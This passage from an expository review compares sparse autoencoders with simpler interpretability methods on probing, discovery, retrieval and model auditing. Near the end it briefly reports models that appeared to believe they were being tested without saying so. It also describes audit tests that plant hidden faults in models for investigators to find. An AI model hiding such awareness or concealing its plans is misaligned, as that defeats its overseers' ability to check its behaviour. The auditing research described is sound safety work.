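If someone already knows which concept to look for, simpler tools often beat an SAE. *Position* describes two large comparisons from 2025. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained one set of classifiers on Gemma-2-9B's activations and another on an SAE's latents. The SAE gave no advantage, even when there were few examples, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some training labels were wrong.

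*Position* attributes this to the SAE's code containing less information than the activation, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a compact description can make learning easier even though it leaves things out. If latents matched useful concepts closely, a classifier should need fewer examples to find the right one. Training with few examples was a fair test of this benefit, and SAEs didn't show it.

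The other comparison is AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, which covers 500 concepts. For detection, four methods beat the SAE, including asking a language model whether a text contains the concept. For steering, the model had to answer an ordinary question, such as where to go today, while bringing in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model judged whether the answer was fluent and relevant and included the concept. Putting the concept in the prompt and further training the model on suitable answers both worked better than turning up a latent.

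AxBench chose each latent by how well its activity predicted whether a text contained the concept, which may have hurt the SAE's results. According to Hoang and colleagues, a study by Arad and others found that the latents that detect a pattern in the input are often different from those with an understandable effect on the output. Choosing latents by their effects made SAEs better at steering. But someone who only wants the model to mention a bridge can ask for that in the prompt, so they would still have little reason to train an SAE.

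Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own negative results on practical tasks in March 2025 and announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

### Looking for concepts nobody has named

In all these tests, someone specified the concept in advance. *Position* argues that SAEs are better suited to finding out which concepts matter. For example, to learn what makes people click on a news headline, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on vectors for headlines, selected the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. The descriptions became hypotheses, such as that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using a topic model, and people rated them as more helpful.

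Discovery can tolerate faulty latents because the final test doesn't use them. If a latent suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, a researcher can have people or a language model mark every headline about a protest, then count the clicks. A bad label or a gap in the latent won't affect that count, whereas the same gap in a detector would cause errors every time someone used it. Testing the hypotheses can rule out false leads, but it can't reveal missed ones, because a subject with no latent in the SAE never reaches the list and nobody learns that it is missing.

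The same approach can apply to the language model itself. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a method closely related to SAEs to study how a model writes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". A unit for "rabbit" was active before the model had written any of the second line, a point where few people would have thought to build a detector for that word. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and the researchers confirmed it by intervening on the model.

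In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Jiang, Sun and colleagues used latents to explore large collections of text. They passed each document through Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, recorded the activity of 65,536 latents at every token, and kept each latent's highest value. This gives each document a long, sparse list of numbers, each with a label.

The SAE method compared two collections by counting how many documents in each activated each latent and looking for the largest differences. A language model then checked whether those differences were real. In a comparison of answers from ten chatbots, xAI's Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in a question about 20 percentage points more often than the others. On average, the differences suggested by the SAE method were larger than those suggested by a language model that read the answers directly. The SAE method also processed between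 about a half and an eighth as many tokens, partly because the lists of active latents for one chatbot's answers could be reused in several comparisons.

Jiang and colleagues also looked for latents that often occurred together despite having unrelated labels. In a sample of 10,000 examples from the training data of Tulu 3, an open language model, prompts with mathematics and lists often went with answers that activated a latent for "hope", because those answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". When the researchers tested Tulu on new prompts of this kind, it used the phrase too. It sometimes also used the phrase in answers about programming, especially when the question had several parts and featured a named character. A related Llama model without this training never used it. A language model asked to find odd correlations in the same data had missed this one.

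This use of SAEs avoids the question of whether latents are the model's own units. Llama was used only to process the texts, most of which came from other models. A latent had to pick out a pattern that someone could check in the texts. Errors still matter. Jiang and colleagues warn that absorption makes latents imperfect labels for text, and that the results depend on what the SAE learned from its training data.

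### Sparse factors return to document retrieval

Jiang and colleagues also searched for documents by properties such as tone. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", a search with ordinary dense vectors returned a text about loops, while a search with the SAE returned one that kept repeating the same French phrase. *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied SAEs to LSI's original task of finding documents by subject.

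They started with dense retrievers, language models trained to turn queries and documents into vectors so that related texts end up close together. For each retriever, they trained a TopK autoencoder on the vectors of individual tokens, with 32,768 latents and 16 active at a time. They used general web text and no examples of queries or relevant documents. To represent a document, they added up the codes of its tokens and took the square root of each total. Then they treated each latent as if it were a word and ranked the documents with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. For ordinary words, the score of document D for query Q is

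$$\sum_{t\in Q}\log\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1K}$$

Here N is the number of documents, nₜ is how many of them contain word t, and fₜ is how often t occurs in D. K is larger for long documents, and k₁ is a constant. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. In a million documents, a word found in 1,000 has a weight of 6.9 and one found in 100,000 has a weight of 2.2. The fraction limits how much repetition raises the score. If k₁ is 1.2 and K is 1, ten occurrences count about twice as much as one. When latents replace words, fₜ becomes the latent's total in the document, and the latent's strength in the query multiplies each term.

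The table gives average scores on BEIR, a collection of 15 retrieval tests. The measure, nDCG@10, is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results, and its maximum is 1.

| Model | Its own scoring | BM25 on its latents |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever (one vector per text) | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic (one vector per text) | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 0.547 | 0.500 |
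| BERT, without retrieval training | – | 0.245 |

BM25 on the actual words scored 0.419, and the latents of all three retrievers scored higher. On many collections, LSI did less well against word matching. BERT's latents scored far lower than BM25, so most of the information about which texts belong together must come from the retriever's training, not from the SAE.

Contriever gained the most on LIMIT, a test designed to be hard for systems that represent each document as a single vector. It found under 3% of the relevant documents in its first 20 results with its own scoring and 51% with latents, though plain BM25 found 95%. Part of this gain may come from keeping information about individual tokens rather than from the SAE's directions. GTE-ModernColBERT, which already compares texts token by token, lost accuracy on BEIR when Clavié and colleagues replaced its scoring with latents. A random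 dictionary like Korznikov's would be a good control for measuring how much of the score depends on learned latents.

This ranking depends on the choice of axes, unlike LSI's. Rotating the axes would make nearly every latent active in nearly every document, so BM25 could no longer distinguish rare latents from common ones. Clavié and colleagues found that latents were distributed like words, with a few very common and many rare. About a third of the latents stood for particular words, such as "bridge". A tenth covered close synonyms, such as "buy" and "purchase", and most of the others covered broad subjects, such as archaeology.

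The retrieval scores are therefore evidence that the SAE's axes are useful, but not that they are the only right ones, because another training run might find different latents that work equally well. This wouldn't matter for a search engine as long as the same SAE encodes the queries and the documents.

### What laboratories do with dictionaries in 2026

Anthropic still used SAEs to investigate its models in 2026. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers start from a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly and pick out the active latents that suggest a more general tendency, such as distress or awareness of being tested. They can then watch for the same latents in other conversations, or trace how those latents contribute to the model's answers.

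The main difficulty is that even a short conversation can produce thousands of active latents, many of which concern grammar or particular words. To address this, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried averaging the activations over a whole message and training an SAE on the averages. With an L0 of 50, a message of 300 tokens then gives about 50 active latents instead of up to 15,000. LSI similarly represents each document with one vector.

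In one example, a chatbot said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95. The most active latents in an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE had a latent for wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged SAE's description of a message 77% of the time. But when the judge had to pick the right message out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged latents and 95% with the ordinary ones, which often identify exact words.

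SAEs are no longer central to either Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's plans. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. In the past year it has moved towards work that can improve safety soon, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and catching plans that a model doesn't write down. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and six colleagues). It now tries to choose problems that matter for safety and measure its progress by experiment. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited as one influence Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

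Anthropic has also developed tools that need no dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The description replaces the sparse code, so nobody has to label latents afterwards. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true explanations, so the researchers checked such findings with other methods.

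Other researchers are returning to single neurons, which SAEs were originally used to replace because they seemed hard to interpret. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for a famous early case of this problem. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an old image model seemed interpretable, but ordinary design improvements made at least 99% of them easy to interpret, without a larger model or different training data. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in language models. Steering the models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. For detecting harmful text, neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than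 keyword search.

These results raise the baseline for SAEs. In 2023 the obvious alternative to latents was neurons, which people thought were unreadable, so a readable latent was already an advance. If neurons are often readable too, an SAE is worth training only if it does something better than neurons do.

### LSI's standard applied to SAEs

LSI was useful because it retrieved more relevant documents than word matching on some collections, even if people disagreed about what its factors meant. Researchers can likewise test whether SAEs outperform a simpler method on a task, provided they choose the task before looking at the latents and give both methods the same data and tuning. SAEs pass this test in some cases, such as suggesting hypotheses about headlines or finding odd patterns in training data. On the evidence so far, they mostly fail it at detecting or producing a concept that someone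 has already named.

For safety work, a suitable task is finding a planted fault. A researcher trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, then gives it to investigators without telling them what the fault is. Some investigators get the new tool and others get only the usual ones, and the researcher compares how many in each group find the fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran this kind of test with AI agents as investigators, and the agents with natural language autoencoders did better than the baselines. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons also help to uncover hidden behaviour. Testing SAEs, neurons and plain questioning on the same planted faults would show what the SAEs add. LSI's mixed record suggests using many different faults, since a method that does better than others on one collection can easily do worse on the next.
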